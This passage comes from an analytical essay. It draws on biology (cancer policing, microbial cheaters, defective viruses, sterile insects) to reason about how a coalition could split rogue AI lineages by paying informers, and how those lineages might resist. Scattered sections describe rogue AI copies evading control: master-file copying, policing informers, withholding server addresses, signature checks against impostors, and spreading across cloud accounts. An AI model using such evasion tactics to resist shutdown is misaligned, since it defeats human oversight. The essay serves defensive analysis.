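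Plants and sponges are a problem for the simplest version of Buss's argument. A tree makes flowers from shoots that may have spent decades producing leaves. Rigid walls hold plant cells in place, so a cell that multiplies too fast usually forms a lump but can't spread, which may make early sequestration less necessary. That reason doesn't apply to sponges, whose cells crawl around the body. Sponges also make eggs and sperm from cells that previously did other work. Mitochondrial mutation rates are mostly low in plants and sponges, as the rival explanation predicts. But early sequestration evolved independently in only a few branches of the animal family tree, and those branches differ from sponges in many other ways, so the comparison can't settle the dispute.

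For rogue AIs, the equivalent of a germline would be a master file that was never run. Every new member would be copied from it, and no working member could alter it. A member could still hoard computing power while it ran, but copying itself would gain it nothing in the next generation. Lineages might adopt this arrangement for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a clean backup, and be harder to divide as a result.

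### Cancer in large bodies

Cancer is the closest natural equivalent to internal defection that becomes a greater threat over time. A cancer is a lineage of cells that multiplies at the expense of the body. A larger body has more cells in which a cancer can start, and a longer life gives each cell more chances to start one.

Suppose a mouse has a 5 per cent chance of developing cancer during its life, that each of its cells carries the same small independent risk, and that a human has a thousand times as many cells. The human's chance of avoiding cancer would be 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³, even before counting the longer lifespan. In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that humans get cancer far less often than that. This mismatch between body size and cancer rates is now called Peto's paradox.

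The best-known explanation comes from elephants. The gene TP53 makes a protein that stops a cell from dividing, or makes it destroy itself, when its DNA is damaged. Human cells have two copies of this gene. *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants and Comparative Cellular Response to DNA Damage in Humans* (Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues, 2015) reports at least 40 in African elephant cells. After a dose of radiation, elephant white blood cells destroyed themselves about twice as often as human ones. The paper also estimates, from records of 644 elephant deaths, that about 5 per cent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people. Most of the extra copies are shortened duplicates, so it is still uncertain how many do anything useful.

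This sort of policing can do the body little harm if it starts only when needed. In *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes* (2002), Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues studied mice whose p53 protein was too active. The mice had fewer tumours but aged early. In the same year, García-Cao and colleagues gave mice an extra copy of the gene with its normal controls, and these animals resisted tumours and aged normally. In the earlier model, policing lineages lost a fixed share of their growth. Policing hard only after a suspicious event could bring that share close to zero, and then even weak offers would favour policing.

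Researchers now dispute whether large species avoid cancer. In *Cancer risk across mammals*, Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2022) examined records of 110,148 zoo animals from 191 species and found that the risk of dying from cancer was largely independent of body size and life expectancy. In *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, Compton, Mellon and colleagues (2025) used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species, including birds, reptiles and amphibians. They found more tumours in larger species, though the relationship was weak, and fewer in species with long pregnancies. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) also found more cancer in larger species.

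These results contradict the claim that body size makes no difference to cancer risk, but size may still matter far less than the number of cells would suggest. An elephant has roughly a hundred thousand times as many cells as a mouse, and nobody has found a difference in risk close to that large. Butler and colleagues also report that birds and mammals whose ancestors evolved large bodies unusually quickly have less cancer than their size would predict, as one would expect if rapid increases in size had selected for better defences. Zoo records are an imperfect guide, since captive animals often outlive wild ones and many species have only a few dozen post-mortems.

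This is the evidence from nature that best supports the idea that mounting pressure to defect leaves better-policed survivors. But a body has an advantage over its cancers that Birch wouldn't have over the coalition. Almost every cancer dies with its host, so each new one starts from scratch against defences that pass from parent to offspring. The exceptions are cancers that spread between animals, including some in dogs and Tasmanian devils, much as the Cape bee lineage spreads between hives. Unlike tumours, defenders who make offers also remember what worked and can change how much they offer after a failed campaign.

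The rewards for cheating also differ. A cheating worker's gain is limited by the colony's food, and a cheating cell's by what the body can supply. A coalition, however, could offer an AI copy something its lineage could never provide, such as a safe and legal existence. Insect colonies and animal bodies mostly faced temptations that arose within the group, so we can't learn from them how policing would work against an outsider who keeps improving its offer.

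### The groups that left no record

Comparisons of living species such as honeybees, hornets and elephants are hard to interpret because of survivorship bias. Species that failed to suppress their cheaters may have died out long ago, and the comparisons leave them out.

All seven species in which workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons had worker policing. Two histories could produce that result. In one, a hundred species acquired queens with many mates, 93 died out without ever developing policing, and the seven that developed it survived. In the other, only seven species ever acquired such queens, and all seven developed policing and survived. The living species would look the same in both cases. If rogue lineages followed the first history, internal conflict would destroy most of them, and the offers would be a good bet even though the survivors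 would be well policed. If they followed the second, the offers would destroy almost no lineages and would leave every one policed.

Family trees recover some of the missing history by showing which trait came first. Hammond and Keller judged it most likely that policing is ancient in hornets and their relatives, and that one branch, *Dolichovespula*, later lost or weakened it. If so, multiple mating by some queens did not cause policing to arise in these wasps, and lineages can lose policing as well as gain it. Hammond and Keller also suspected that the published examples were unrepresentative because researchers had looked for policing mainly where the theory predicted it.

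It is uncertain whether policing even helps groups compete with one another. Ratnieks and Wenseleers list as an open question whether coercion helps insect species compete with others by making their societies more efficient. The backfire claim depends on something similar being true of rogue lineages, since the well-policed ones have to take over what the poorly policed ones leave behind. We can't answer this question by counting living species, because we would also need a record of the groups that failed.

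## Laboratory evolution with microbial cheaters

In experiments with microbes, researchers can count the populations that die out as well as those that last. They freeze an ancestor, start several populations from it, and expose them to cheaters. They can later thaw the ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

### Resistance in a social amoeba

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is an amoeba that lives alone in soil and eats bacteria. When food runs out, thousands of amoebas gather into a slug, which crawls to a new place and turns into a fruiting body. About a fifth of the cells die to form a stalk, and the rest climb it and become spores. A cheater is a strain that contributes less than its share to the stalk and so makes up more than its share of the spores. Some cheaters can still build a stalk when alone, but obligate cheaters can't, so they leave no spores without cooperators to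 exploit. Cheating arises easily. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023) cites a screen that found over 100 genes whose loss seems to cause it.

Khare, Santorelli and colleagues (2009), in *Cheater-resistance is not futile*, exposed a pool of randomly mutated amoebas to an unchanging cheater for four cycles. This selected for mutants that resisted the cheater, sorting among variants that the researchers had created beforehand. Hollis (2012) let the cheaters evolve in some populations but not in others, and found resistance only where the cheaters couldn't evolve.

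His experiment lasted ten generations, which may have been too short. In *Concurrent coevolution of intra-organismal cheaters and resisters* (2015), Levin, Brock and colleagues used four populations that Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues had already taken through 31 rounds of growth, starvation and spore formation. All four descended from one clone. Each round began with a random mixture of a million spores, so a new cheating mutant always had cooperators around it. By the end, at least half the clones in each population could not form fruiting bodies on their own, and most of these were cheaters.

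Levin and colleagues mixed 25 of these non-fruiting clones from each population with either the original ancestor or 25 clones from the same population that still cooperated. The cheaters made up a quarter of each mixture. They accounted for 66 per cent of the spores on average when mixed with the ancestor, but 34 per cent when mixed with the cooperators that had evolved alongside them, which was not a statistically significant gain over their initial share.

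Single clones varied much more. In twelve pairings of one cheater with one evolved cooperator, the cheater had an advantage in four, a disadvantage in six and neither in two. Some cooperators had no resistance, while others apparently exploited the cheater in return.

Even partial resistance can delay a takeover for a long time. The averages imply that the ratio of cheaters to cooperators rises 5.8-fold per round against the ancestor but only 1.6-fold against the evolved cooperators. A single cheater among a million spores would therefore reach half the population in about 8 rounds at the first rate and about 31 at the second. These estimates ignore any differences in growth between rounds and assume the advantage stays constant, but the slower spread may help explain why no population had died out by round 31. Many were producing fewer spores by then, and Levin and colleagues don't rule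 out eventual extinction.

### Policing in a social bacterium

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* also builds fruiting bodies when it starves. Its known cheaters make too few spores on their own but outcompete cooperators in a mixture. In *MyxoEE-5*, an experiment that Manhes and Velicer published in 2011, four populations of cooperators went through 20 cycles of growth in liquid followed by starvation alongside a cheater. Each cycle, the researchers killed the cheater with an antibiotic and then added it again from the original stock, so the cheater couldn't adapt.

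The cheater outcompeted the *Myxococcus* cooperators at first, but by the end they outcompeted it and also suppressed other cheaters they had never met. Resistance in *Dictyostelium* looks narrower. *Specialization and Trade-Offs in The Evolution of Resistance to Cheating* reports that amoebas readily evolved resistance to several cheaters, but that each strain did best against the one it had evolved with. If a rogue lineage's policing were equally specialised, perhaps scanning only for messages to the coalition's known addresses, defenders could get round it by changing how informers made contact. Policing as broad as that of *Myxococcus* would be harder to get round.

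The policing bacteria produced fewer spores than their ancestor when no cheater was present, and they cheated on that ancestor when mixed with it. Manhes and Velicer called this "selfish policing". In Infection Control Today, Velicer described policing as one of several ways to control social conflict, alongside moving away from the cheaters. If a rogue AI lineage evolved policing under pressure, its policing members might likewise exploit the others.

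### Restraining a cheater or only avoiding it

A strain that loses nothing to a cheater may have stopped the cheating or may only have become hard to exploit itself. Adding a bystander strain can distinguish the two. When Manhes and Velicer mixed evolved police with the cheater and the original cooperator, the cooperator benefited from the police, which showed that the police restrained the cheater.

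Nobody knows how they inhibit the cheater, but *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a 2024 review of cooperation in *Myxococcus*, says biologists suspect a substance is responsible. It compares this with another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, whose cooperators release cyanide that cheaters can't break down.

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can use both methods. It releases molecules that gather scarce iron, and non-producers can take the iron without making the molecules. *Intragenomic epistasis negatively impacts within-species coevolutionary arms races* (McFadyen, 2024) reports that the bacterium can deny these cheaters the benefit by making a version of the molecules that only other producers can use, or it can kill them by releasing toxins.

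The amoeba experiments show less about restraint. Khare and colleagues called resistance "noble" when the resistant strain didn't exploit others. This definition covers how the strain treats its partners, but not whether it protects a third strain. *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) lists noble resistance among the limits on amoeba cheaters, along with high relatedness and a preference for developing with relatives. Levin and colleagues thought it unlikely that their cooperators had simply separated from the cheaters, because the fruiting bodies looked healthy and uniform, and cheaters alone should have produced defective ones.

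Suppose a copy in Ash stops telling its siblings which servers it uses. An informer can no longer betray that copy, but it can still reveal everyone else's addresses. When Birch's guards lock an informer out, they protect copies that took no precautions. Both habits would spread under defection offers, but only locking out informers is policing. Withholding addresses might even make the lineage less dangerous, since copies that share little information would struggle to run a large operation together. Defenders could use captured copies to tell the two habits apart. They would place a resistant copy, an unprotected copy and an informer in a sealed network, then check whether the unprotected copy lost less than it would have without the resistant one.

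### Cheaters that bring down the group

*Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (Fiegna and Velicer, 2003) reports much worse outcomes for the same bacterium. The researchers mixed cheaters with ordinary cooperators and took the mixtures through several cycles of starvation and regrowth, this time without removing the cheaters between cycles. They counted both types after each stage. Some cheaters persisted at high frequency with little effect on total population size. Others persisted after a population crash, died out while the cooperators survived, or drove the whole population extinct.

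The population crashes because cheaters can make spores only with help from cooperators. As the cheaters spread, fewer cells cooperate, fewer spores survive starvation, and the next cycle begins with a smaller population. If the cooperators die out, the cheaters can't survive the next famine.

In one population, an obligate cheater evolved back into a cooperator, which Fiegna, Yu and colleagues (2006) named Phoenix. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reports that most of their mixtures died out, but in this one a single mutation in the cheater's DNA produced a strain that left more survivors than either original strain. The mutation affected a small RNA molecule that helps control when development starts. Phoenix was also immune to exploitation by the cheater it came from.

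Phoenix shows that a population can recover from a collapse more cohesive than before, and that the new cooperators can descend from its cheaters. But this recovery happened only once, among mixtures that mostly went extinct, so we can't use it to estimate how often populations recover. If rogue lineages behaved similarly, defenders who had driven a lineage close to collapse would still need to look for a few survivors with new habits, including among its former hoarders.

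*Evolution of cooperation and conflict in experimental bacterial populations* (Rainey and Rainey, 2003) describes a cooperative group of bacteria that collapsed because of cheaters that arose within it. In an unshaken vial of broth, some *Pseudomonas fluorescens* mutants make extra glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Making glue slows a cell's growth, but the mat benefits its members. Mutation soon produces cells that live in the mat without making glue. These cheaters grow faster and weaken the mat until it collapses. They did better with glue-makers present than without them, which distinguishes them from cells that merely grow faster.

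### Groups that reproduce through their cheaters

In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) used these mats to test selection among groups. Each mat began from a single glue-making type. In one treatment, a mat had to stay intact for the first phase of its life cycle and produce some cheaters, which don't make glue. The researchers used those cheaters to start a three-day second phase, during which glue-makers had to reappear. They then founded the next mat from one colony of the most common glue-making type. In the other treatment, they purged the cheaters and founded new mats directly from glue-makers.

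At first, lines depended on chance mutations to move from one phase to the other, and a line that failed died out. An initial experiment put 120 lines through this cycle. In the main experiment, selection favored lines that persisted, and the lines that reproduced through cheaters evolved a genetic switch between the two forms. Groups became better at producing new groups even as their cells became worse at multiplying. Neither change occurred when the researchers purged the cheaters.

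Hammerschmidt and colleagues described this as the fitness of groups becoming separate from the fitness of cells. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues object that the two can't separate if one measures both over the same period, because groups consist of cells. A cell that multiplies more slowly this week may leave more descendants after several group generations. They argue that the experiment changed which traits trade off against each other. Several of the original researchers, including Hammerschmidt and Rainey, co-wrote this criticism.

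Whichever description is right, the experiment matters for rogue lineages because selection among groups turned cheating into a means of reproduction without guards. A copy that deserted Birch with some stolen computing power could help Birch reproduce if it later founded another lineage with Birch's habits, even though its desertion might look like a loss. Defenders would therefore have to make sure that informers they paid and released didn't start new lineages elsewhere.

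### What separated survival from collapse

The experiments differed in many ways at once, but one difference lines up fairly well with their results.

| Experiment | Did researchers reset the cheaters each cycle? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Khare and colleagues | Yes | Resistance after 4 cycles |
| *MyxoEE-5* | Yes | Policing after 20 cycles |
| Hollis | In some populations | Resistance only against cheaters that couldn't evolve |
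| Levin and colleagues | No | Partial resistance after 31 rounds |
| Fiegna and Velicer | No | Persistence, crashes or extinction |
| Rainey and Rainey | No | Collapse of the mats |

Resetting the cheaters keeps pressure on the cooperators without letting the cheaters take over, so the cooperators have as many cycles as they need to adapt. A defection offer that moves informers into storage could have the same effect, because the coalition can repeat it the next month. The lineage would face the same temptation repeatedly without filling up with defectors, much as in the experiment that produced police. Giving informers computing power and leaving them in place would resemble the other design and might make a lineage collapse from within. But it would also help rogue copies multiply, a serious drawback given that the bacterial populations collapsed only some of the time.

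Prior variation probably explains some of the difference in speed. Khare and colleagues began with a pool of mutants and found resistance after only four cycles, while the four populations in *MyxoEE-5* each began from one strain and depended on useful new mutations. But even when variation is present, cheating may not determine which variants win. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* (2010), Saxer, Brock and colleagues mixed eight wild *Dictyostelium* clones and followed twelve populations at low relatedness for 130 generations of growth and twelve at high relatedness for 200. The clones' frequencies changed differently under the two treatments, but their ability to cheat didn't explain the difference. Similarly, which rogue lineages survive offers to defect might depend more on growth or luck with servers than on policing.

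Bottlenecks limit cheaters in bacteria much as they do in animal bodies. Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, reduced populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* every four days to one of six sizes, from a thousand cells to a hundred million. Cheaters were more common in populations that restarted from more cells. But bottlenecks did not favor every cooperative trait in *Myxococcus*. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, tracked growth, predation, spore formation in fruiting bodies, and germination, and found that severe bottlenecks positively selected only growth and fruiting-body formation. A rogue lineage that restarted from one saved copy might therefore stay loyal without getting better at everything its members do together.

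The environment can also supply the boundaries between groups. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025) gives the example of reeds in a pond, each of which can support a separate mat of bacteria. If a mat collapses, cells from a neighbouring mat can replace it, so selection acts on whole mats before the cells have evolved any means of reproducing as a group. Separate cloud accounts could similarly divide rogue copies into groups. If defenders closed accounts one at a time and left room for groups in other accounts to expand, they might unintentionally select for groups that hold together.

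The frequency of cheaters matters partly because common types produce more mutants. *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats* (Morgan, Quigley and colleagues, 2012) found that rare *Pseudomonas fluorescens* cheaters could fail to invade in an unfamiliar environment, because most of the helpful mutations arose among the far more numerous cooperators. A virulent parasite had a similar but weaker effect. A rare policed lineage would have the same disadvantage. In the earlier model, policed members began as 1 per cent of the population, so 99 per cent of new tricks for surviving raids would first appear in loose lineages. That could slow the shift towards policing, at least until the lineages copied one another's tricks.

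Cheaters may not gain the same advantage every time. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2025), in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, found that the resources available to *Myxococcus* strains before starvation affected whether one cheated on the other. A test of whether a rogue copy will inform could likewise give different results depending on how much computing power the copy has.

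### Cause and by-product

Species comparisons didn't show whether policing evolved in response to conflict or existed before it. An experimenter can find out which came first by adding a cheater to a population and later comparing the descendants with a thawed sample of the ancestor. But the descendants have also had many more generations to adapt to the laboratory, so a difference isn't necessarily due to the cheater.

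Levin and colleagues discuss this problem. Their strain came from amoebas collected in 1933, so it had already had more than 75 years to adapt to laboratory life and ten rounds to adapt to the experiment's exact conditions. General adaptation could also explain the result only if it helped the cooperators more than the cheaters living beside them. These are good reasons to think that the cheaters mattered, though a comparison with populations that evolved without cheaters would have been better evidence.

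Schaal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*, tested *Myxococcus* cooperators that had evolved in the laboratory without meeting cheaters. These cooperators differed from their vulnerable ancestor by fewer than 20 mutations, yet a cheater that exploited the ancestor could not exploit them. In *Testing the coordination hypothesis*, *Dictyostelium* populations that went through 30 transfers without forming a slug also ended up cheating less. Some resistance is evidently a by-product of other changes. By-products might account for part of the result in *MyxoEE-5*, but they would less easily explain why its police protected a bystander.

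*Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution*, a 2021 experiment with *Myxococcus*, had a design that could separate these causes. Populations from one ancestor developed alongside partners that were cooperative, cheating or openly hostile. Comparing the populations that had cheating partners with those that had the cooperative one separates the effect of cheating from the effect of having any partner.

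A similar test of defection offers would use AI agents in a sealed network. One set of lineages would receive offers, a second would lose the same number of members to random deletion, and a third would be left alone. If policing spread equally in the first two sets, losing members would be enough to explain it, and defenders would have no special reason to fear the offers. If policing spread only in the first set, the researchers could stop the offers and see whether it lasted.

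## Treatments that use defective or sterile versions of the target

Some medical treatments and pest-control programmes fight a population with defective or sterile versions of its own members. Doctors have tried adding viruses that can't make all their own proteins, and farm agencies release insects that mate but leave no young. These are the closest biological tests of divide-and-rule, because an outside party chooses the non-cooperator and can keep supplying it. But the coalition in the invented case wants to win over members that a lineage already has, while most of these methods add newcomers, so they resemble sending impostors into Cedar more than paying an informer in Birch.

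### How a shortened virus steals

A virus multiplies inside a cell using proteins that its genome encodes. One of them, the replicase, copies the genome. Others form the capsid, the shell that carries a copy to the next cell. When several viral genomes infect the same cell, each may be able to use proteins that another encoded. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* (Leeks, West and Ghoul, 2021) treats these shared proteins as public goods, and calls a genome a cheat if it uses them without making them.

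Most such cheats arise when a copying error deletes part of the genome. The shortened genome can multiply only in a cell that also contains a complete virus, but it takes less time to copy because it is shorter. Biologists use the term "defective interfering particle" for a capsid that contains such a genome. One shortened poliovirus genome lacks the whole region that encodes the capsid, so it can't spread from cell to cell alone. In cells that also contain complete poliovirus, more than 1,000 times as many shortened genomes as complete ones end up in capsids.

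That success can't last, because the cheat can replicate only in cells that also contain a complete virus. If complete viruses are distributed at random and average five per cell, more than 99 per cent of cells contain at least one. If the average falls to 0.05, only about 5 per cent do, and defective particles that enter the other cells can't replicate. *Repeatable Population Dynamics among Vesicular Stomatitis Virus Lineages Evolved under High Co-infection* (Williams, Morales and colleagues, 2016) describes a cycle in which selection favours defective particles when they are rare and opposes them when they are common. Vaccine manufacturers limit these particles by periodically restarting their cultures from few viruses.

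### Viruses that stopped copying their cheaters

Vesicular stomatitis virus (VSV), which infects livestock, has provided most of the evidence on resistance. Horodyski and Holland (1980), in *Viruses isolated from cells persistently infected with vesicular stomatitis virus*, used a defective particle to establish an infection that lasted for years in hamster cells, and took viruses from the cells at intervals. By day 34, the complete virus was much less susceptible to that particle, and it kept changing for more than five years. At five to nine hours per round of replication, which is typical of similar viruses, 34 days would allow at most about 160 rounds.

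In *Vesicular stomatitis virus mutants resistant to defective-interfering particles*, O'Hara, Horodyski and colleagues (1984) found that resistant viruses accumulated stable mutations step by step within the last 54 letters at one end of the genome, where replication begins.

*Co-evolution of a filamentous bacteriophage and its defective interfering particles* (Horiuchi, 1983) describes a similar contest in a thread-shaped virus that infects bacteria. The complete virus became resistant to its defective particles, and new ones then appeared that could interfere with the resistant virus.

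DePolo, Giachetti and Holland (1987) followed VSV through hundreds of transfers to fresh cells. They never diluted the virus, so complete and defective genomes kept meeting in the same cells. They froze viruses along the way and later tested them against one stock of defective particles from transfer 200. Resistance rose and fell, and at its peaks, suppressing a virus took about 100,000 times as many defective particles as suppressing the most sensitive one. Viruses were most resistant to defective particles from their recent past and remained vulnerable to those from the distant past and from later transfers.

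Later work traced one mutant's resistance to its replicase, which had become worse at copying the defective genomes but still copied the complete one. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* (Muthupandiyan and Yin, 2026) describes the loss of fitness from such changes as minimal. No virus inspects anything, but this is verification in the report's sense because the shared replicase now favors complete genomes over defective ones. It also counts against any plan that relies on impostors, since a signature check would do the same job for Birch with a similarly small burden.

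The rise and fall of resistance is more encouraging for defenders. A lineage that adjusts its checks to current impostors may drop the checks that caught earlier ones, so old methods are worth keeping. They might not work again, though. VSV also accumulated mutations that prevented it from returning exactly to an earlier form, and an AI lineage could keep a record of every trick it had seen.

### When evasion is too costly

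Muthupandiyan and Yin built a model to work out when a virus can escape. Each virus and each defective particle has a position in a space of traits, and the closer the two are, the more the particle interferes. The virus grows fastest at one position, and moving a distance x away from it reduces its growth rate by αx², where α sets how steeply growth falls.

Suppose that all the defective particles sit at the best position and the virus moves two units away. Interference follows a bell curve, so it falls to e⁻², or about 14 per cent of its maximum. At α = 0.025, the move lowers the virus's growth rate by 10 per cent of its maximum, which is worthwhile if the interference was severe. At α = 0.5, the same move would lower it by twice the maximum, so the virus has to stay despite the interference. In the full simulations, too, the virus stayed at its best position when α was 0.5 or more, however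 strong the interference. At low values it left, and the defective particles evolved to follow it.

Of 10,000 model runs, each with random parameter values, about a quarter ended in a chase and about 70 per cent in steady coexistence. The model is abstract and underestimates how far resistance can go, because its viruses became only 10 to 50 times more resistant at their peaks, compared with 100,000 times in DePolo's experiment.

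One of its results is that a chase was less likely when complete viruses frequently produced new defective particles, because each new particle matched the virus that produced it. Similarly, an informer that defects from Birch today has today's keys and knows today's rules, while an impostor that defenders built from a copy captured in spring has only the keys and rules from spring. An offer that keeps attracting genuine members could therefore stay effective for longer than a supply of fakes.

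### Engineered particles and the claim that they resist escape

Medical researchers hope to use defective particles as treatments and call them therapeutic interfering particles. *Exploiting Genetic Interference for Antiviral Therapy* explains that drugs, unlike viruses, do not mutate, persist in the body or pass from person to person. An engineered particle could do all three because the virus would copy it and carry it along. The particle can sustain itself only if each cell that contains it leads to more than one new cell that contains it.

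The claim that HIV could not easily escape such particles rests on a conflict between two selection pressures. Suppose an infected cell makes enough capsid protein for 1,000 capsids and contains ten particle genomes for every HIV genome. If all the genomes compete equally for capsids, HIV fills about 91. A mutant that made half as much protein would leave fewer capsids for the particles, but it would also fill only about 45 itself. In earlier models, this conflict blocked escape within one patient. Rast, Rouzine and colleagues (2016), in *Conflicting Selection Pressures Will Constrain Viral Escape from Interfering Particles*, argued that it would also constrain escape as HIV spread through a population.

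The argument works only if the virus can't change how the capsids are divided. VSV made an equivalent change through its replicase. HIV may be able to do something similar, because Muthupandiyan and Yin note that the particle's ability to take capsid protein depends on how closely one short sequence, involved in pairing genomes, matches the virus's own. A virus that altered this sequence might still make as much capsid protein as before but lose less of it. They also point out that the HIV models considered specific mutations against an unchanging treatment, whereas real interfering particles would mutate too.

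The animal results are encouraging. Pitchai and colleagues (2024), in *Engineered deletions of HIV replicate conditionally to reduce disease in nonhuman primates*, gave macaques a single injection of engineered particles and infected them with a highly pathogenic relative of HIV. The treatment lowered the amount of virus in their blood more than a thousandfold. The particles were still detectable after six months, and sequencing showed no sign of escape. Gruell, Odidika and Schommers (2024), in *Therapeutic interfering particles against HIV*, describe the work as a successful proof of concept. However, the study involved few animals, and six months is short compared with a lifelong HIV infection.

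*Quantifying the Inhibitory Efficacy of HIV-1 Therapeutic Interfering Particles* contrasts the macaque results with human trials of defective particles, which showed no benefit. Its model predicts that an infected cell would still produce some HIV even when engineered particles outnumber HIV particles ten to one.

Evidence from people who naturally carry defective HIV is disputed. Hariharan and colleagues (2025), in *Superinfection promotes replication and diversification of defective HIV-1 proviruses*, studied a defective genome from one patient, with deletions resembling those in an engineered particle. In laboratory cells that already carried this genome, each HIV-infected cell went on to infect an average of 0.84 new cells instead of 6.40, few enough for an infection to die out. Yet the patient still had HIV in the blood, and the researchers doubted that the interference mattered much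 there. *Limitations of inferring antiviral efficacy of interfering particles from observational natural histories* replies that the natural genome is a poor guide because the engineered one has many more deletions and can't make any HIV protein. That is a fair reason not to reject the treatment, but it leaves the macaques as the main evidence that it works in a living body.

*A single-administration therapeutic interfering particle reduces SARS-CoV-2 viral shedding and pathogenesis* (Chaturvedi, Beutler and colleagues, 2022) reports that one dose made infected hamsters less ill and reduced the amount of virus they shed. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Identification of a therapeutic interfering particle* (2021), found that a single dose kept suppressing the virus in continuously growing cultures. Both results are compatible with a high barrier to resistance, but neither experiment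 lasted nearly as long as the VSV experiments in which resistance kept evolving.

Resistance may be harder to evolve in influenza for a different reason. The virus's genome has eight separate segments, and *Defective interfering influenza virus confers only short-lived protection against influenza virus disease* suggests that resistance might need mutations in every one. In the same study, mice without a working adaptive immune system received a defective influenza particle along with the virus, and they fell ill later than usual. Virus taken from the sick mice's lungs after 16 days hadn't become resistant, so the treatment had failed for some other reason. Defenders who stopped getting informers could easily misdiagnose the cause, because the lineage might have started policing or the informers might all have left already.

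Birch has a problem similar to HIV's because its members need the same server addresses that an informer would sell. Defenders would do well to pay for information like this that every working member needs. Birch could still escape as VSV did, by changing which members get what. It could give each copy only the addresses its current task requires.

### Bacterial cheaters as medicine

Many bacteria cause disease with molecules they release into their surroundings, and these can be public goods too. *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention strategies* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2009) proposed deliberately infecting patients with cheaters, strains that benefit from the molecules but don't make them. As the cheaters spread, the infection should become milder. The cheaters could also carry a useful weakness, such as susceptibility to an antibiotic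 that the original infection resists. Doctors could then wait for the cheaters to take over before giving the antibiotic.

Rumbaugh and colleagues (2009) tested the first part in *Quorum sensing and the social evolution of bacterial virulence*. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases signalling molecules that, when enough cells are present, trigger production of shared enzymes that help it attack tissue. The researchers infected burned mice with normal bacteria, mutants that couldn't take part in this signalling, or a mixture. In the mixed infections, the mutants became a larger share of the bacteria, and fewer mice died than in infections with only normal bacteria.

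The experiment was too short to show whether the normal bacteria would evolve resistance to the cheaters. The laboratory evidence gives reason to expect resistance if treatment lasted long enough, because a doctor who kept adding cheaters from the same frozen stock would be repeating the design of *MyxoEE-5*, in which bacteria evolved policing. The Trojan horse has an advantage over that design because it ends with an antibiotic, so the cheaters only need to outcompete the normal bacteria once.

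A comparable plan against Birch would use an offer to draw in or expose as many members as possible, then shut everything down at once. Shutting down forty addresses in one night, rather than ten a week for a month, would deny the guards four weeks of practice.

### Drugs that block a shared good

A drug can also turn every bacterium into a cheater by stopping production of a shared molecule. A mutant that resists the drug starts producing the molecule again, but its neighbours use it without spending resources to make it. This can leave the resistant mutant worse off than the bacteria the drug still works on.

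The arithmetic comes from the public goods game that Leeks and colleagues use for viruses. Each unit that a member contributes becomes M units, which all N members of the group share equally. With M = 20 and N = 100, a lone producer spends 1 unit and gets back 0.2. Producing evolves only if r × M is greater than 1, where r is the average relatedness of a producer to its group, itself included, so here r must be above 0.05. A lone producer among 100 unrelated cells has r = 0.01, so resistance can't spread. If the producer founds a new infection alone, r is 1 and resistance does very well.

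Mellbye and Schuster (2011), in *The Sociomicrobiology of Antivirulence Drug Resistance*, tested this idea without using a drug. They mixed a few normal *P. aeruginosa* cells with many mutants that couldn't respond to the signals. The normal cells stood in for drug-resistant bacteria, and the mutants for bacteria that a drug had disabled. On one food, growth required an enzyme that cells release, so all the cells could use the products. The mutants exploited the normal cells, the population started growing late, and the normal cells didn't become more common. On the other food, growth required an enzyme that stays with the cell that makes it, so the normal cells kept the benefit and became more common.

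In the review *Targeting virulence* (2014), Allen, Popat and colleagues concluded more broadly that how readily bacteria evolve resistance to a drug depends on what the drug blocks. Resistance should spread slowly, or not at all, if the blocked trait mainly helps neighbours or gives the bacteria no advantage where the drug acts. But the experiment used well-mixed cultures, whereas in a body, resistant cells may grow in clumps and mostly help one another.

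This finding is less useful to defenders than it first appears, because near-identical copies lack the feature that delays resistance in bacteria. Policing is itself a shared good, so if the coalition disabled a swarm's program for logging traffic, unrelated models might each leave the rebuilding to others. But Birch's copies all start from the same instructions, which brings r for a policing rule close to 1.

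### Sterile males and the females that refuse them

In the sterile insect technique, a factory rears huge numbers of a pest, sterilises the males with radiation and releases them. A wild female that mates only with a sterile male has no surviving young. Japan used the method on its southern islands against the melon fly, a fruit fly that attacks cucumbers, melons and other crops.

During the campaign, Hibino and Iwahashi (1991) reported in *Appearance of wild females unreceptive to sterilized males on Okinawa Is.* that wild females had apparently started to reject the factory's males. McInnis, Lance and Jackson (1996) later reported similar behaviour in the Mediterranean fruit fly in Hawaii. Selection could easily produce this behaviour, because a female that inherits a preference for wild males is far more likely to leave offspring. If that is what happened, verification evolved in the wild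 against impostors that people released on purpose.

It is hard to be sure that females evolved to reject the released males. Males bred for many generations in a factory may court differently or less well than wild ones, and then females would reject them more often without having changed. Comparing females from treated and untreated places helps, but those populations may have differed before the releases began.

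Whatever the cause, Japan still eradicated the melon fly from Okinawa and its neighbouring islands by 1993. An invented example shows how both things can be true. Suppose an island has a million wild females and a million wild males, and without treatment the population would multiply by five each generation. A factory releases nine million sterile males per generation. Ordinary females mate once, with whichever male they meet. One female in a hundred is choosy and accepts sterile males only a quarter as readily as wild ones. Daughters inherit this trait from their mothers.

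| Generation | Ordinary females | Choosy females | Choosy share |
|---|---|---|---|
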